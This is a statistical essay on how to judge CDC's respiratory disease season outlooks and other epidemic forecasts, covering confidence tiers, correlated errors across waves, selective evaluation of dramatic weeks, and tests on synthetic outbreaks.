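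CDC does not regard the outlooks as forecasts. According to CDC's *Evaluating the 2023-2024 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook*, the first one offered potential scenarios and "was not intended as a prediction or a forecast". CDC repeated this about the 2024–25 outlook. The description fits the scenarios, which show what would follow from certain assumptions, but it fits less well when CDC "expects" or "projects" a similar peak. Those statements can turn out to be wrong, a hospital would plan around them as it would around a forecast, and CDC itself later compares them with the data.

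### Ten statements and their outcomes

The table lists the main statements about hospitalizations and severity that are specific enough to check, all from the original outlooks. Rates are per 100,000 people and refer to the peak week, except in the first row, which gives the total for the season.

| Season | Statement | Confidence | Right if | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Total hospitalizations similar to last season | Low to moderate | Within 20% | 264.3, down from 308.1 (−14%) | Right |
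| 2023–24 | COVID-19 peak about as high as last winter's | Low to moderate | Within 20% | 7.7, down from 10.9 (−29%) | Wrong |
| 2024–25 | Combined peak similar or lower | Low | Less than 20% higher | 19.3, down from 21 (−8%) | Right |
| 2024–25 | COVID-19 peak similar or lower | Moderate | Less than 20% higher | 4.2, down from 7.8 (−46%) | Right |
| 2024–25 | Influenza peak similar or lower | Moderate | Less than 20% higher | At least 11.2, up from 8.9 (+26% or more) | Wrong |
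| 2024–25 | RSV peak similar or lower | Moderate | Less than 20% higher | 3.9, down from 4.2 (−7%) | Right |
| 2025–26 | Combined peak similar | Low to moderate | Within 20% | 16.6, down from 19.5 (−15%) | Right |
| 2025–26 | COVID-19 peak similar or higher | Probably moderate | Less than 20% lower | 2.0, down from 4.2 (−52%) | Wrong |
| 2025–26 | Influenza season of moderate severity | Probably moderate | CDC classes it as moderate | Moderate | Right |
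| 2025–26 | RSV peak similar | Moderate | Within 20% | 3.0, down from 3.9 (−23%) | Right according to CDC, wrong on the figures |

The 2023–24 statements come from the *2023-2024 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2024), which CDC first issued in September 2023. The outlook gave a single tier for the whole assessment and did not define "similar". CDC did not apply the 20% limit to total hospitalizations until its evaluation a year later. In that evaluation, CDC noted that the COVID-19 peak was lower than the previous winter's but did not count this as a miss. CDC also expected influenza to "fall in the typical range of severity" and RSV to return to normal seasonal patterns, but the table leaves out these expectations because CDC gave no limits for either.

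For 2024–25, CDC defined the 20% limit for the combined peak, and the table also applies it to each disease. CDC's evaluation does not give the influenza peak, but it must have been at least 11.2. Influenza peaked in the same weeks as the combined rate, which reached 19.3, and that season COVID-19 never rose above 4.2 or RSV above 3.9. CDC classed the season as high-severity, the first since 2017–18, and acknowledged that it differed substantially from what the experts had expected.

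The outcomes for 2025–26 come from CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, which does not include confidence tiers. A notice from the South Dakota Association of Healthcare Organizations (SDAHO), *CDC releases respiratory illness season outlook* (2025), gives "low to moderate confidence" for the combined peak. A summary in RT Magazine gives moderate confidence for RSV.

The August tiers for COVID-19 and influenza have to be inferred. Center for Outbreak Response Innovation's *CORI Community of Practice November Special Session* (2026) includes slides that Rebecca Kahn of CDC presented on December 19, 2025. By then, CDC had moderate confidence in its COVID-19 and RSV statements and low confidence in its influenza statement. The slides attribute the low influenza tier to subclade K, a new branch of the H3N2 virus that CDC had not yet had to consider in August. The August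 influenza tier must therefore have been higher, and was most likely moderate. For COVID-19, the slides record a change in wording since August but none in confidence, so the August tier was probably moderate as well.

### RSV and the 20% limit

CDC describes the 2025–26 RSV peak as "approximately 20% lower" than the previous one and therefore consistent with the outlook. But the peak fell from 3.9 to 3.0, a drop of about 23%. Rounding can't account for the difference, because even the most favorable unrounded values, 3.85 and 3.05, would give a drop of 20.8%.

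The result also depends on which version of the data is used. In March, CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2026) put the highest RSV rate so far at 3.2, which is 18% below 3.9, so the statement was right by that figure. Later reports lowered the rate for the same week to 3.0. Such revisions are normal in surveillance data (the combined peak for 2024–25 also changed, from 19.3 to 19.5), but they can change a result that depends on a difference of 0.1.

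### Which measure of influenza severity?

CDC's August statement on influenza in 2025–26 was about severity "based on peak week hospitalization burden". CDC's *2025-2026 United States Flu Season* classifies severity by visits for influenza-like illness, hospitalizations and deaths. The overall classification was moderate, and CDC counted the August statement as right.

The result might have been different if it had been based on hospitalizations alone. They peaked at 13.3 per 100,000, well above the 2017–18 peak of 10.2, which CDC had used in its first outlook as an example of a high-severity influenza peak. The comparison is rough, because CDC's surveillance network covers only 8–10% of the population and testing practices vary. It shows why an outlook should name the exact measure by which it will be judged, but not that CDC misclassified the season.

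CIDRAP's *US flu season receding but still deadly, with 12 more child deaths* reported that CDC classed the season as moderate for adults but high-severity for children. CDC's confidence statement covered all ages together, and the agency had warned that some age groups might have a severe season.

### "Similar", "similar or lower" and "similar or higher"

The statements' wording changed from year to year. In 2024–25, all four were "similar or lower", which covers two of the three possible outcomes, so only a large rise could prove them wrong. In 2025–26, the combined and RSV statements were "similar", so a large change in either direction would contradict them. The COVID-19 statement was "similar or higher", so only a large fall could contradict it.

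These choices affect the record as much as the epidemics do. If CDC had again predicted "similar or lower" for COVID-19 and RSV in 2025–26, both predictions would have come true, as would five of the six moderate-confidence statements overall. If it had predicted just "similar" for all the single-disease peaks in both seasons, only two of the six would have come true under a strict 20% limit for RSV.

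CDC narrowed its COVID-19 expectation mid-season, in December 2025, from "similar or higher" to "similar" because no new variant able to evade much existing immunity had appeared. The peak came about two weeks later and was less than half as high as the previous winter's. CDC was right to remove "or higher", but neither version of its expectation allowed for a lower peak.

### Vaccine estimates with moderate confidence

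The 2024–25 outlook also gave ranges for how well vaccines would prevent hospitalization, all with moderate confidence. CDC later compared these ranges with the studies then available:

| Vaccine or immunization | Experts' range | Study estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 33–50% | 41% and 55% (adults) |
| COVID-19 | 40–60% | 45–46% (adults 65 and over with normal immunity) |
| RSV, older adults | 73–88% | 80% and 91% |
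| RSV, infant immunization | 85–95% | 90% |

CDC called the influenza results "in line with expert estimates", although one of the two fell outside the range, which is reasonable for a range built from 50% intervals. The RSV studies covered the 2023–24 season, before the outlook, so they can't test the experts' predictions for the season ahead. The study estimates are also uncertain. For these reasons, the table of ten statements leaves out the vaccine ranges.

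CDC did not evaluate the experts' estimates of how many people would be vaccinated. The experts had expected RSV vaccine coverage among older adults to be "up to 35%". RT Magazine reports that coverage among people aged 75 and over reached 47.5% that season, but the experts seem to have meant a broader group by "older adults". CDC gave that group's coverage in the previous season as 24%, compared with 28.8% for people aged 75 and over.

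### Updates made when the season is well under way

CDC updated the outlook four times in 2023–24, three times in 2024–25 and twice in 2025–26, and its headline assessment stayed the same each time. Counting every update as a separate statement would turn three correct statements into 12, although there were only three outcomes. Some of the later updates also needed little foresight, such as the one in March 2026, which came two months after the combined peak.

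In January 2024, CDC raised its confidence from "low to moderate" to "moderate" because activity was approaching the previous season's peak. In the week ending December 30, admissions for COVID-19 and influenza had reached 86% of that peak. This was a sensible reason for more confidence, but it would be unfair to compare the January statement with one from September and attribute any greater accuracy to the higher confidence tier.

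The January tier also seems to refer to a different quantity. A footnote to the update explains that peak rates had already reached levels similar to the previous season's, but that CDC had "lower confidence" in the cumulative number because several months remained. CDC nevertheless used the cumulative number to evaluate the headline statement. Recording the January update as "total hospitalizations similar, moderate confidence" would therefore attach the tier to the wrong claim.

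### The apparent reversal

CDC made all three headline statements with less than moderate confidence, and all three were right. Of the six statements with moderate or probably moderate confidence, four were right by CDC's judgment, or three if the 20% limit is applied strictly to RSV. At first sight, CDC's lower-confidence statements have been more accurate.

The gap is smaller if one includes the 2023–24 statement about the COVID-19 peak, which had the same low to moderate tier as the rest of that outlook, because the lower tiers then have three right out of four. Using the December 2025 tiers would widen the gap again. CDC had by then moved the influenza statement to low confidence, and it came true, so the lower tiers would have four right out of five and the moderate tier three out of five at best.

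A more serious problem is that CDC gave its lower tiers mainly to totals for all three diseases, and moderate confidence only to statements about single diseases. Totals may be easier to predict because errors for the separate diseases can cancel out.

Suppose three diseases have equally high peaks in the same week, and each peak changes from year to year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30%. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, each disease has about a 50% chance of staying within 20% of its previous peak. The standard deviation for the total is 30%/√3, or about 17%, which gives the total a 75% chance of staying within 20%. A forecaster with no special knowledge would therefore be right more often about the total than about any one disease.

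Something like this happened in all three seasons. CDC described two scenarios for the 2023–24 combined peak, and the actual peak fell between them, but COVID-19 was lower than in either scenario and RSV was higher. In 2024–25, COVID-19 fell by nearly half while influenza rose by at least a quarter, and the total changed by only 8%. In 2025–26, the COVID-19 peak was far below expectations, but the total stayed within the limit.

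This advantage may be shrinking. Influenza has made up a growing share of peak-week hospitalizations, and most of them in 2025–26, so the other two diseases are less able to offset a large error about influenza.

CDC did have a reason to be less confident about the combined peak, which depends on both when and how high the three diseases peak. In 2025–26, RSV peaked seven weeks after COVID-19. If all three diseases had peaked in the same week, the total would have been 18.3 instead of 16.6. Both totals are within 20% of the previous season's 19.5, so timing mattered less than it might have.

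The headline statements were also close to the simplest possible forecast, that the total would be the same as last year's. Anyone who made that forecast each summer would have been right all three times, because the total never changed by more than the 20% limit. The successes are therefore little evidence of whether CDC can foresee a change in the total.

The labels do no better if they are read as a guide to stability, meaning that low-confidence statements should be more likely to change. The headline statements had the lower confidence labels but never changed during a season, whereas in 2025–26 CDC narrowed its COVID-19 statement and lowered its confidence in its influenza statement. However, broad wording such as "similar" can hide shifts in the underlying probabilities.

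Nor does the record show that CDC's moderate-confidence statements were overconfident, because CDC has not said how often they should come true.

### The same winter in numbers

In October 2025, Metaculus published forecasts for the same four quantities, with 50% intervals:

| Peak per 100,000 | Median | 50% interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 17.4 | 14.7–20.9 | 16.6 |
| Influenza | 9.8 | 8.4–11.2 | 13.3 |
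| COVID-19 | 4.1 | 2.8–5.9 | 2.0 |
| RSV | 3.5 | 2.9–4.0 | 3.0 |

Two of the four outcomes fell inside their intervals, as expected of 50% intervals, although four related forecasts can't show that the intervals were well calibrated. The widths of the intervals relative to their medians also differed in a way that CDC's tiers did not. The COVID-19 interval was by far the widest, and its forecast had the largest relative error. The influenza interval was the narrowest, but its forecast had the second-largest error, so the widths were only partly informative about the size of the errors.

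Some of the disputes about CDC's record don't arise with the numerical intervals. The RSV outcome was inside the interval whether the peak was 3.2 or 3.0, so nobody has to decide what "similar" means. For influenza severity, CDC wrote that a moderate season was "likely", while Metaculus gave a 61% chance of a moderate season and a 24% chance of a high or very high one. The 61% forecast can be used to test calibration once there are enough others like it.

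### No high tier, and the season now under way

CDC did not express high confidence in any of the ten statements. It also did not use that tier in its 2023–24 updates or the 2026 summer outlook, even in January 2024, when hospitalizations were already close to the previous year's peak. The record therefore compares only "low", "low to moderate" and "moderate", and CDC did not always distinguish these clearly. In the 2024–25 outlook, it gave the experts' 80% estimate "low confidence" but rated its combined confidence in the assessment "low to moderate".

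For 2026–27, CDC's public summary projects about the same number of peak hospitalizations as the season before. If the 20% limit still applies, the combined peak would have to be between 13.3 and 19.9 per 100,000 for the projection to be correct. Twenter (2026) reported on December 1 in *Hospitalizations rising for flu, COVID and RSV* that rates were rising earlier than usual, which does not yet indicate how high they will go. The summary has no confidence tier, so the result will show whether "the same as last year" was right again, but not whether the tiers are informative.

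### Can scenarios be scored?

Before scoring a scenario, one has to check whether its assumptions held. If they did not, the scenario earns neither credit nor penalty, whether or not the outcome fell within its range.

CDC's two COVID-19 scenarios for 2024–25 show how easily one can judge a scenario's range without first checking whether its assumptions held. CDC projected a peak of 7.2 to 9.7 per 100,000 if the summer wave continued into the season, and 4.2 to 5.8 if it ended earlier. The actual peak was 5.5 in the surveillance system used to calibrate the model, and CDC concluded that the season aligned with the lower scenario. But CDC also said the August outlook had assumed that a variant with high immune escape (the ability to evade existing immunity) would emerge by November. None did, so the range that contained the actual peak rested on an assumption that proved false.

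CDC corrected this in December 2024 with separate scenarios for a winter with and without such a variant. Without one, it expected either no substantial winter wave or one much smaller than the summer wave. No such variant appeared, and the winter wave was smaller than the summer one. The statement deserves some credit because its condition was met, but "much smaller" is too vague to score precisely, and CDC already knew the size of the summer wave by December.

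The 2025–26 scenarios allow a stricter check. RT Magazine reports that CDC projected a COVID-19 hospitalization peak of 3.8 to 5.9 per 100,000 without a new immune-escape variant and 6.7 to 9.5 with one. No such variant became common, so the lower range applied, but the peak was only 2.0 in the network CDC uses for its main comparison. The model was calibrated to a different estimate of hospitalizations, based on emergency department visits, but CDC agreed that it had overestimated the peak and reported that using another data source would not have changed the projections much.

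The scenario model projected timing much better than size. Its median projected date for the peak was January 10, about a week after the actual peak. A single confidence tier for the model would have hidden this difference.

CDC gave its 2026 summer outlook a single confidence rating, moderate, which covers a national projection, a regional projection and the scenario assumptions. The regional projection is the easiest to score. CDC expected more COVID-19 hospitalizations in four health regions in the South and West than in six in the Northeast and Midwest, because the southern and western regions had had little COVID-19 the previous winter. Comparing each region in the first group with each in the second would give 24 comparisons, but all of them would come from the same summer and depend on the same explanation. The national projection is harder to score because CDC did not expect an increase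 "substantially larger" than the winter's without a new variant, but did not say how much larger would count as substantial.

### Can outbreak risk ratings be scored?

CDC's outbreak risk ratings are harder to score than its season outlooks because CDC does not state a frequency for each level on the scale, and the ratings often have no end date. The 2024–25 outlook included one such rating, which was that the risk to the general public from avian influenza H5N1 "remains low". Several US dairy and poultry workers had recently been infected. A few more cases among workers would not contradict the rating, and CDC did not say how many cases in the general public would contradict it.

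Metaculus' October 2025 H5N1 forecast is much easier to check because its outcome will be clear. It gave a 63% chance that H5 viruses would account for fewer than 0.1% of the influenza cases reported by CDC. That share covers only part of what a public health agency means by risk, since a rare infection can still be very dangerous.

With enough ratings, one could test whether infections were more common in populations that CDC rated as high risk than in those it rated as low risk. A high rating could look wrong, however, because it led to vaccination, protective equipment or travel restrictions that prevented the infections.

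The confidence tier on a risk rating needs a separate test. If the tier is read as a claim about how stable the rating is, CDC could test it by recording why it revised each rating, distinguishing changes in the outbreak from changes in what it knew. Raising the risk from low to moderate means the original rating was badly supported if a new study shows that the virus had been spreading widely all along, but not if the virus has since begun to spread more easily.

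## Why a few waves say little

CDC's outlooks cover only three completed winters. A forecasting hub collects many more forecasts, but their errors can be related. A team that forecasts hospital admissions in 50 states every week for 20 weeks makes 1,000 forecasts in a season. They all concern one virus, spreading through a population with much the same immunity everywhere, and the outcomes come from one reporting system. If the season starts unusually early, the team can be wrong in most states at once.

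### The effective number of forecasts

Suppose each forecast counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, with variance v, and any two forecasts from the same wave have correlation ρ. The share of n forecasts that prove right then has a variance made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance of the share = [nv + n(n − 1)ρv] / n² = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the forecasts were independent, the variance would be v/n. The n correlated forecasts therefore measure the team's accuracy only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones would:

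effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 forecasts and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. Adding forecasts for every county would barely change it, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | 50 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts | Most that one wave can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.6 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
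| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The correlation of 0.3 is assumed for illustration. For a team that is right 70% of the time, it means that if one forecast failed, the chance that another from the same wave also failed rises from 30% to 51%. In practice the correlation varies from pair to pair, and ρ in the formula is the average over all pairs. Forecasts for neighboring states in successive weeks, for example, are more closely correlated than forecasts for distant states in different months.

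Real forecasts do miss in many places at once. In FluSight's 2022–23 season, the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals missed 14% of outcomes overall, but in the worst week they missed in 71% of places. If misses were independent and occurred at the average rate, such a week would almost never happen.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomize whole clinics or villages instead of individuals. In an example from *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011), researchers wanted to know whether support workers could raise the share of mothers still breastfeeding at six weeks from 40% to 50%. If the mothers' outcomes had been independent, the researchers would have needed 385 mothers in each arm. But they had to assign whole midwifery teams, and had only 20 for each arm.

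To detect the rise, the trial needs more than 385 × ρ teams per arm, where ρ is the correlation within a team. If ρ is 0.005, the minimum is about 2, so 20 teams are plenty. If ρ is 0.07, the minimum is 27, and 20 teams would be too few however many mothers each team had. The smallest rise the trial could then reliably detect is 12 percentage points, which would take 189 mothers per team. An epidemic wave corresponds to a midwifery team, and the correlation within a wave may well be higher than within a team. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for trials in health professions education, where the members of a cluster share a teaching program or a hospital site.

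### How many waves are enough?

A forecaster with a true success rate of only 29% would get three out of three statements right about 2.5% of the time (0.29³ ≈ 0.025). After three correct statements out of three, the exact 95% interval for the true rate therefore runs from 29% to 100%. After ten out of ten, the lower limit is 69%. Raising it above 90% takes 36 correct statements in a row, all independent.

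Comparing two tiers takes more data than measuring one. Suppose forecasts in the low tier are right 60% of the time and those in the high tier 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), each tier needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent forecasts. For 60% and 80%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.40/0.04, or about 80 in each tier. For 70% and 80%, it is about 290. CDC's record is far smaller, with three lower-confidence headline statements, all right, and six moderate-confidence ones, four of them right. If someone shuffled the tiers among those nine statements at random, the three with lower confidence would all be right 42% of the time.

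If a forecaster assigns the same tier to all of a season's forecasts, the rule from the breastfeeding trial applies. With ρ at 0.3, each tier needs about 80 × 0.3 = 24 waves, so two tiers would take 48 years for a disease with one wave each winter. With three waves in each tier, the chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 80% would be at most about 17%, however many places the forecasts covered.

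A wave with forecasts from both confidence tiers is more useful than a wave with only one, because an analyst can compare the tiers within it. In a sign-flip test, the analyst subtracts the low tier's accuracy from the high tier's in each such wave and adds up the differences. If the tiers are unrelated to accuracy, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The analyst therefore flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed one.

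With four waves there are 16 combinations of signs, so the one-sided p-value would be 1/16, or 0.063, even if the high tier did better in all four. With five waves the lowest possible p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, so a one-sided test needs at least five waves to give a result below 0.05. A two-sided test needs six. Even with five waves, one small reversal can raise the p-value above 0.05. If the high tier does better by 12, 10, 8 and 5 percentage points in four waves and worse by 2 points in the fifth, two of the 32 combinations give a total at least as large as the real one, and the p-value is 0.063.

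### Tiers that differ in more than confidence

Having enough waves does not help if the tiers differ in some other way that affects accuracy. Forecast horizon is the most obvious one. In this invented record, the forecaster uses the high tier mostly for next week and the low tier mostly for four weeks ahead:

| Horizon | High confidence, right | Low confidence, right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 64 of 80 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
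| 4 weeks | 8 of 20 (40%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| Both | 72 of 100 (72%) | 53 of 100 (53%) |

The high tier is ahead by 19 percentage points overall, but the low tier is ahead by five at each horizon. The confidence labels reflect the fact that next week is easier to predict than next month, which hospitals already know. Among forecasts for the same horizon, the labels are slightly misleading. Bracher and colleagues recommend inspecting scores separately by horizon for a related reason: scores for long horizons often vary more and can dominate an average.

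The phase of the wave can produce the same illusion, as it did when Columbia's influenza forecasts from before and after the peak were pooled. An analyst who sorts forecasts by phase should use only what the forecaster knew on the day of the forecast, because sorting by what happened later creates another bias.

Some confidence tiers have no record because they have never been used, such as "high confidence" in CDC's outlooks. We can't tell from this whether the agency has never had a good enough reason to use the tier or is too cautious. Using a tier twice hardly helps, since even if both forecasts proved right, the 95% interval for the tier's true accuracy would start at 16%.

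Analysts can also create a difference in accuracy between confidence tiers by choosing the cutoff. Suppose ten forecasts have stated probabilities from 50% to 95% in steps of five points, and those at 55%, 60%, 80% and 95% prove wrong. If "high confidence" starts at 65%, five of the seven high-confidence forecasts are right (71%), compared with one of the other three (33%). If it starts at 75%, both groups are right 60% of the time. If it starts at 80%, the high-confidence group does worse, at 50% compared with 67%. An analyst who saw the outcomes before choosing the cutoff could report any of these results.

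### Judging only the dramatic waves

People tend to check forecasts after a disaster. In October 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce a statistical problem. If forecasters are judged only when a disaster happens, their best strategy is always to predict one.

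Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a surge in each of 100 weeks, and surges come in 30 of them, so the forecasts are calibrated. A rival says 90% every week. Over all 100 weeks, the calibrated forecaster has a Brier score of 0.21 and the rival a much worse 0.57. But someone who looked back only at the 30 weeks with a surge would prefer the rival, who scores 0.01 in those weeks, while the calibrated forecaster scores 0.49.

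Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger, unpredictable part. The perfect forecaster and the "extremist" both know the predictable part, but the extremist deliberately adds 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes to it.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
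| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst overall but the best for the highest outcomes. Even proper scores show this pattern if the analyst applies them only to those outcomes. On the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for example, where lower is better, the extremist then scores 0.79 and the perfect forecaster 0.96. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. If the predictable part is large enough, the perfect forecaster also wins on the highest outcomes.

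Selecting the most dramatic weeks also makes good forecasters look overconfident. In the same simulation model, the perfect forecaster's 95% intervals contain 95% of all outcomes but only about 67% of the highest 5%. Even a perfect forecaster's coverage would have dropped somewhat at the 2023–24 peak, as FluSight's did, so poor coverage at a peak is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems.

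Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the bias using supermarket sales. If an item sold no units on a given day, its forecast must have been too high, because expected sales are above zero for anything that might sell. Likewise, the forecast for a county with no admissions this week was almost certainly too high, and the forecast for a county with a record number was probably too low. Tichy's solution is to group by forecast instead of outcome. Across all the weeks for which a forecaster expected about 200 admissions, actual admissions should average about 200, but the forecasts for weeks that turned out to have 200 admissions need not average 200.

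An analyst who cares mostly about surges can score every week with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up Brier scores only for whether admissions will exceed high thresholds, such as 500, 600 or 700. This score still penalizes a forecaster who gave a high chance of exceeding 500 in a quiet week. Lerch and colleagues' perfect forecaster gets 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

Weighting scores toward extreme outcomes does not make up for a shortage of surges, though. In one experiment, where each sample was expected to contain only five outcomes in the extreme range, a test using the ordinary log score on all the data was much better at identifying the right forecast than tests using the weighted scores.

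### Revised data and changing epidemics

Revised data can turn a right forecast into a wrong one. This happened to CDC's RSV statement for 2025–26 when judged by a strict 20% limit. Revisions can also distort a whole record, because if late reports usually raise the numbers, forecasts scored too early will generally look too high.

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* took its data for 32 countries from one global database to keep them compatible. The paper acknowledges that this made it difficult to trace the source of lags and inconsistencies between countries, which may have made its assessment less accurate.

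An epidemic can also change so much that past accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of new forecasts. Suppose a team's high-confidence forecasts are right 18 times out of 20 while one variant dominates, and 8 times out of 20 after another replaces it. The combined accuracy of 65% is far from the accuracy in either period. A change in who gets tested or how many people stay at home can have the same effect.

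Sometimes a forecast helps to change the course of an epidemic. During the West African Ebola epidemic, one projection published in the summer of 2014 put the possible number of cases by early 2015 at 1.4 million. The three worst-affected countries eventually reported almost 30,000. The projection assumed no further intervention, and some people later credited it with prompting the international response that prevented that outcome. It would be unfair to call the forecast a failure, but it can't count as a success either, because nobody observed the epidemic without the response.

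### What one Ebola epidemic could show

Forecasters can still learn something about their models from a single outbreak. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (2019), by Funk, Camacho and colleagues, evaluates the weekly forecasts they made during that epidemic for Western Area, a region of Sierra Leone where their model had informed the planning of hospital beds. The region's epidemic lasted 27 weeks, which gave them 24 forecasts for one week ahead and one fewer for each additional week ahead.

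Their model let the transmission rate drift randomly up or down during fitting. They compared 16 ways of projecting the fitted model forward. To test calibration, they checked whether outcomes were spread evenly across the forecast distributions, as Rumack and colleagues did for influenza. They treated a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration and one of 0.01 or less as good evidence of it.

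| Version | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best calibrated | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Published during the epidemic | 0.02 | 0.02 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

All 16 versions did badly four weeks ahead. The best one also became more biased towards overestimating cases as the horizon grew. Funk and colleagues measured this bias on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that the whole forecast distribution lay above the outcome. It rose from 0.13 at one week to 0.30 at three weeks and 0.44 at five. The model tended to project too many cases because it could not predict that transmission would keep falling as more isolation beds opened and people became more cautious.

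The team had not published the best version available. Funk and colleagues found that the ranking of the versions hardly changed from very early in the epidemic, so if they had checked calibration as they went along, they would have noticed the problem and switched. This result from one outbreak is useful because all the versions were tested on the same weeks and data.

The best version's general calibration is much less certain. A p-value of 0.26 from 24 forecasts means only that the test did not detect a problem, and Funk and colleagues stress that passing it does not guarantee calibration. They also chose this version from 16 using the same outcomes they tested it on. The low p-values at longer horizons also call for some caution. Successive four-week forecasts share three of their four weeks, so only about five of the 21 forecasts at that horizon do not overlap. A test that treats all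 21 as independent will reject a calibrated model too often.

The choice of model also depended on the measure. Two weeks ahead, a simple statistical model that used only past case numbers failed the calibration check (p = 0.03) but had a better (lower) ranked probability score than the best-calibrated version, 43 compared with 50. One epidemic isn't enough to show which of the two would do better in the next.

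Funk and colleagues could have learned more from the same epidemic. They made forecasts for districts throughout Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, but to save storage space they kept the full forecast distributions only for Western Area. The published graphs and summary numbers were not enough for a wider evaluation.

### 324 synthetic outbreaks

Researchers can simulate waves when real ones are scarce. The organizers of an Ebola forecasting challenge did so in 2015 because the real epidemic had already ended in most places. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) did so on a much larger scale in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. They argue that the forecasts in the US COVID-19 hub are not independent, because they cover places with similar transmission, and set out to build a more varied test.

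The researchers used Covasim, a program that simulates a respiratory disease spreading from person to person, with a population of one million modeled on Sweden's. They searched for the four settings that made outbreaks differ most, such as the share of infected people who develop symptoms. They then halved, kept or doubled each setting, which gave 81 combinations. They ran each combination with four patterns of mobility (how much people move around): constant, seasonal, interrupted by lockdowns, and copied from a Swedish region during the pandemic. This produced 324 outbreaks.

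Fourteen models then forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead, at 20-day intervals. Béchade and colleagues dropped days with fewer than ten people in hospital, which left 2,549 forecast dates, about eight per outbreak. If the outbreaks were independent and ρ within each was 0.3, these dates would provide as much information as about 830 independent forecasts, compared with at most 3.3 from a single wave.

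With that many, they could test whether predictions are more accurate when models agree. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 14 predictions divided by their mean, and error as the percentage by which the median prediction missed. Both measures are relative, so the larger numbers in large outbreaks could not by themselves create a correlation. For seven-day forecasts, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.51, not far below the theoretical maximum of about 0.6 for these data. Errors were small when the models agreed closely, but ranged from small to very large when they disagreed.

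This is some of the best evidence that a forecast's stated uncertainty can be informative, but it has a weakness that more simulations would not remove. Béchade and colleagues calculated one correlation across all stages of the outbreaks, and the models' relative performance depended strongly on the stage. One statistical model was among the best when transmission was very high but fell behind six others when it was low. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the stage of the outbreak. Their data would allow a check within each stage, because they classified every forecast date by how many people each case was infecting at the time. They also showed that a forecaster could estimate this number from past data alone, well enough to choose among models.

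The 324 outbreaks are also less varied than 324 real ones would be, because they all come from one simulator and each mobility pattern recurs in 81 of them. Everyone is susceptible at the start, so Béchade and colleagues say the results do not apply to seasonal influenza. The hospital data arrive without delays or errors. Above all, a simulator can produce only the kinds of surprise that its programmers allowed for. It can't show how reliable forecasters' confidence is when an unexpected variant arrives or hospitals change what they report.

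Results from synthetic outbreaks did not fully carry over to real COVID-19 data from five countries in 2020. Changing the models' weights with the rate of transmission was the best way to combine them in the synthetic outbreaks, but taking the median was better on three of four measures in the real data. Only one of the 14 models had a smaller average percentage error than the baseline when forecasting the real data 14 days ahead, whereas most had beaten it in the simulations. This check compared the accuracy of models and combinations, but did not test whether disagreement predicted error.

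Simulation can also reveal the true probability of an outcome, which no real epidemic can. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested language models on simulated worlds, including epidemics among 5,000 people. They stopped each epidemic on day 20, asked for forecasts of new infections by days 40 and 60, and then replayed it 1,000 times from that day with different random events. If an event happens in 300 of the 1,000 replays, its probability is about 30%, and a forecast of 50% is too high whatever happens in any one replay. A real epidemic runs only once, so a single 50% forecast can't be shown to be wrong.

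Replays remove the luck within an epidemic but not the differences between epidemics. Lee and colleagues used only four epidemics, which differed only in how easily the disease spread. They have some evidence that failures in simulated worlds also occur in the real world. In a strategy game, outcomes far in the future exceeded the language models' 75% quantiles 56% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 25%. The models' forecasts of historical US measles data had the same fault.

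### When many places and diseases do help

More places and diseases add information, since epidemics differ between states and a single winter can include influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. The figure of 3.3 effective forecasts per wave may therefore seem too pessimistic, but how much information they add depends on what the epidemics have in common.

In *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of dependence in economic forecasts that cover many countries. Under weak dependence, each country's results resemble those of its neighbors but not those of distant countries, and the uncertainty in the average shrinks towards zero as more countries are added. Under strong dependence, a common shock such as a financial crisis affects every country, and some uncertainty remains however many are included. They found strong dependence when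 they compared growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund for 29 countries, and again in inflation forecasts for 127 countries.

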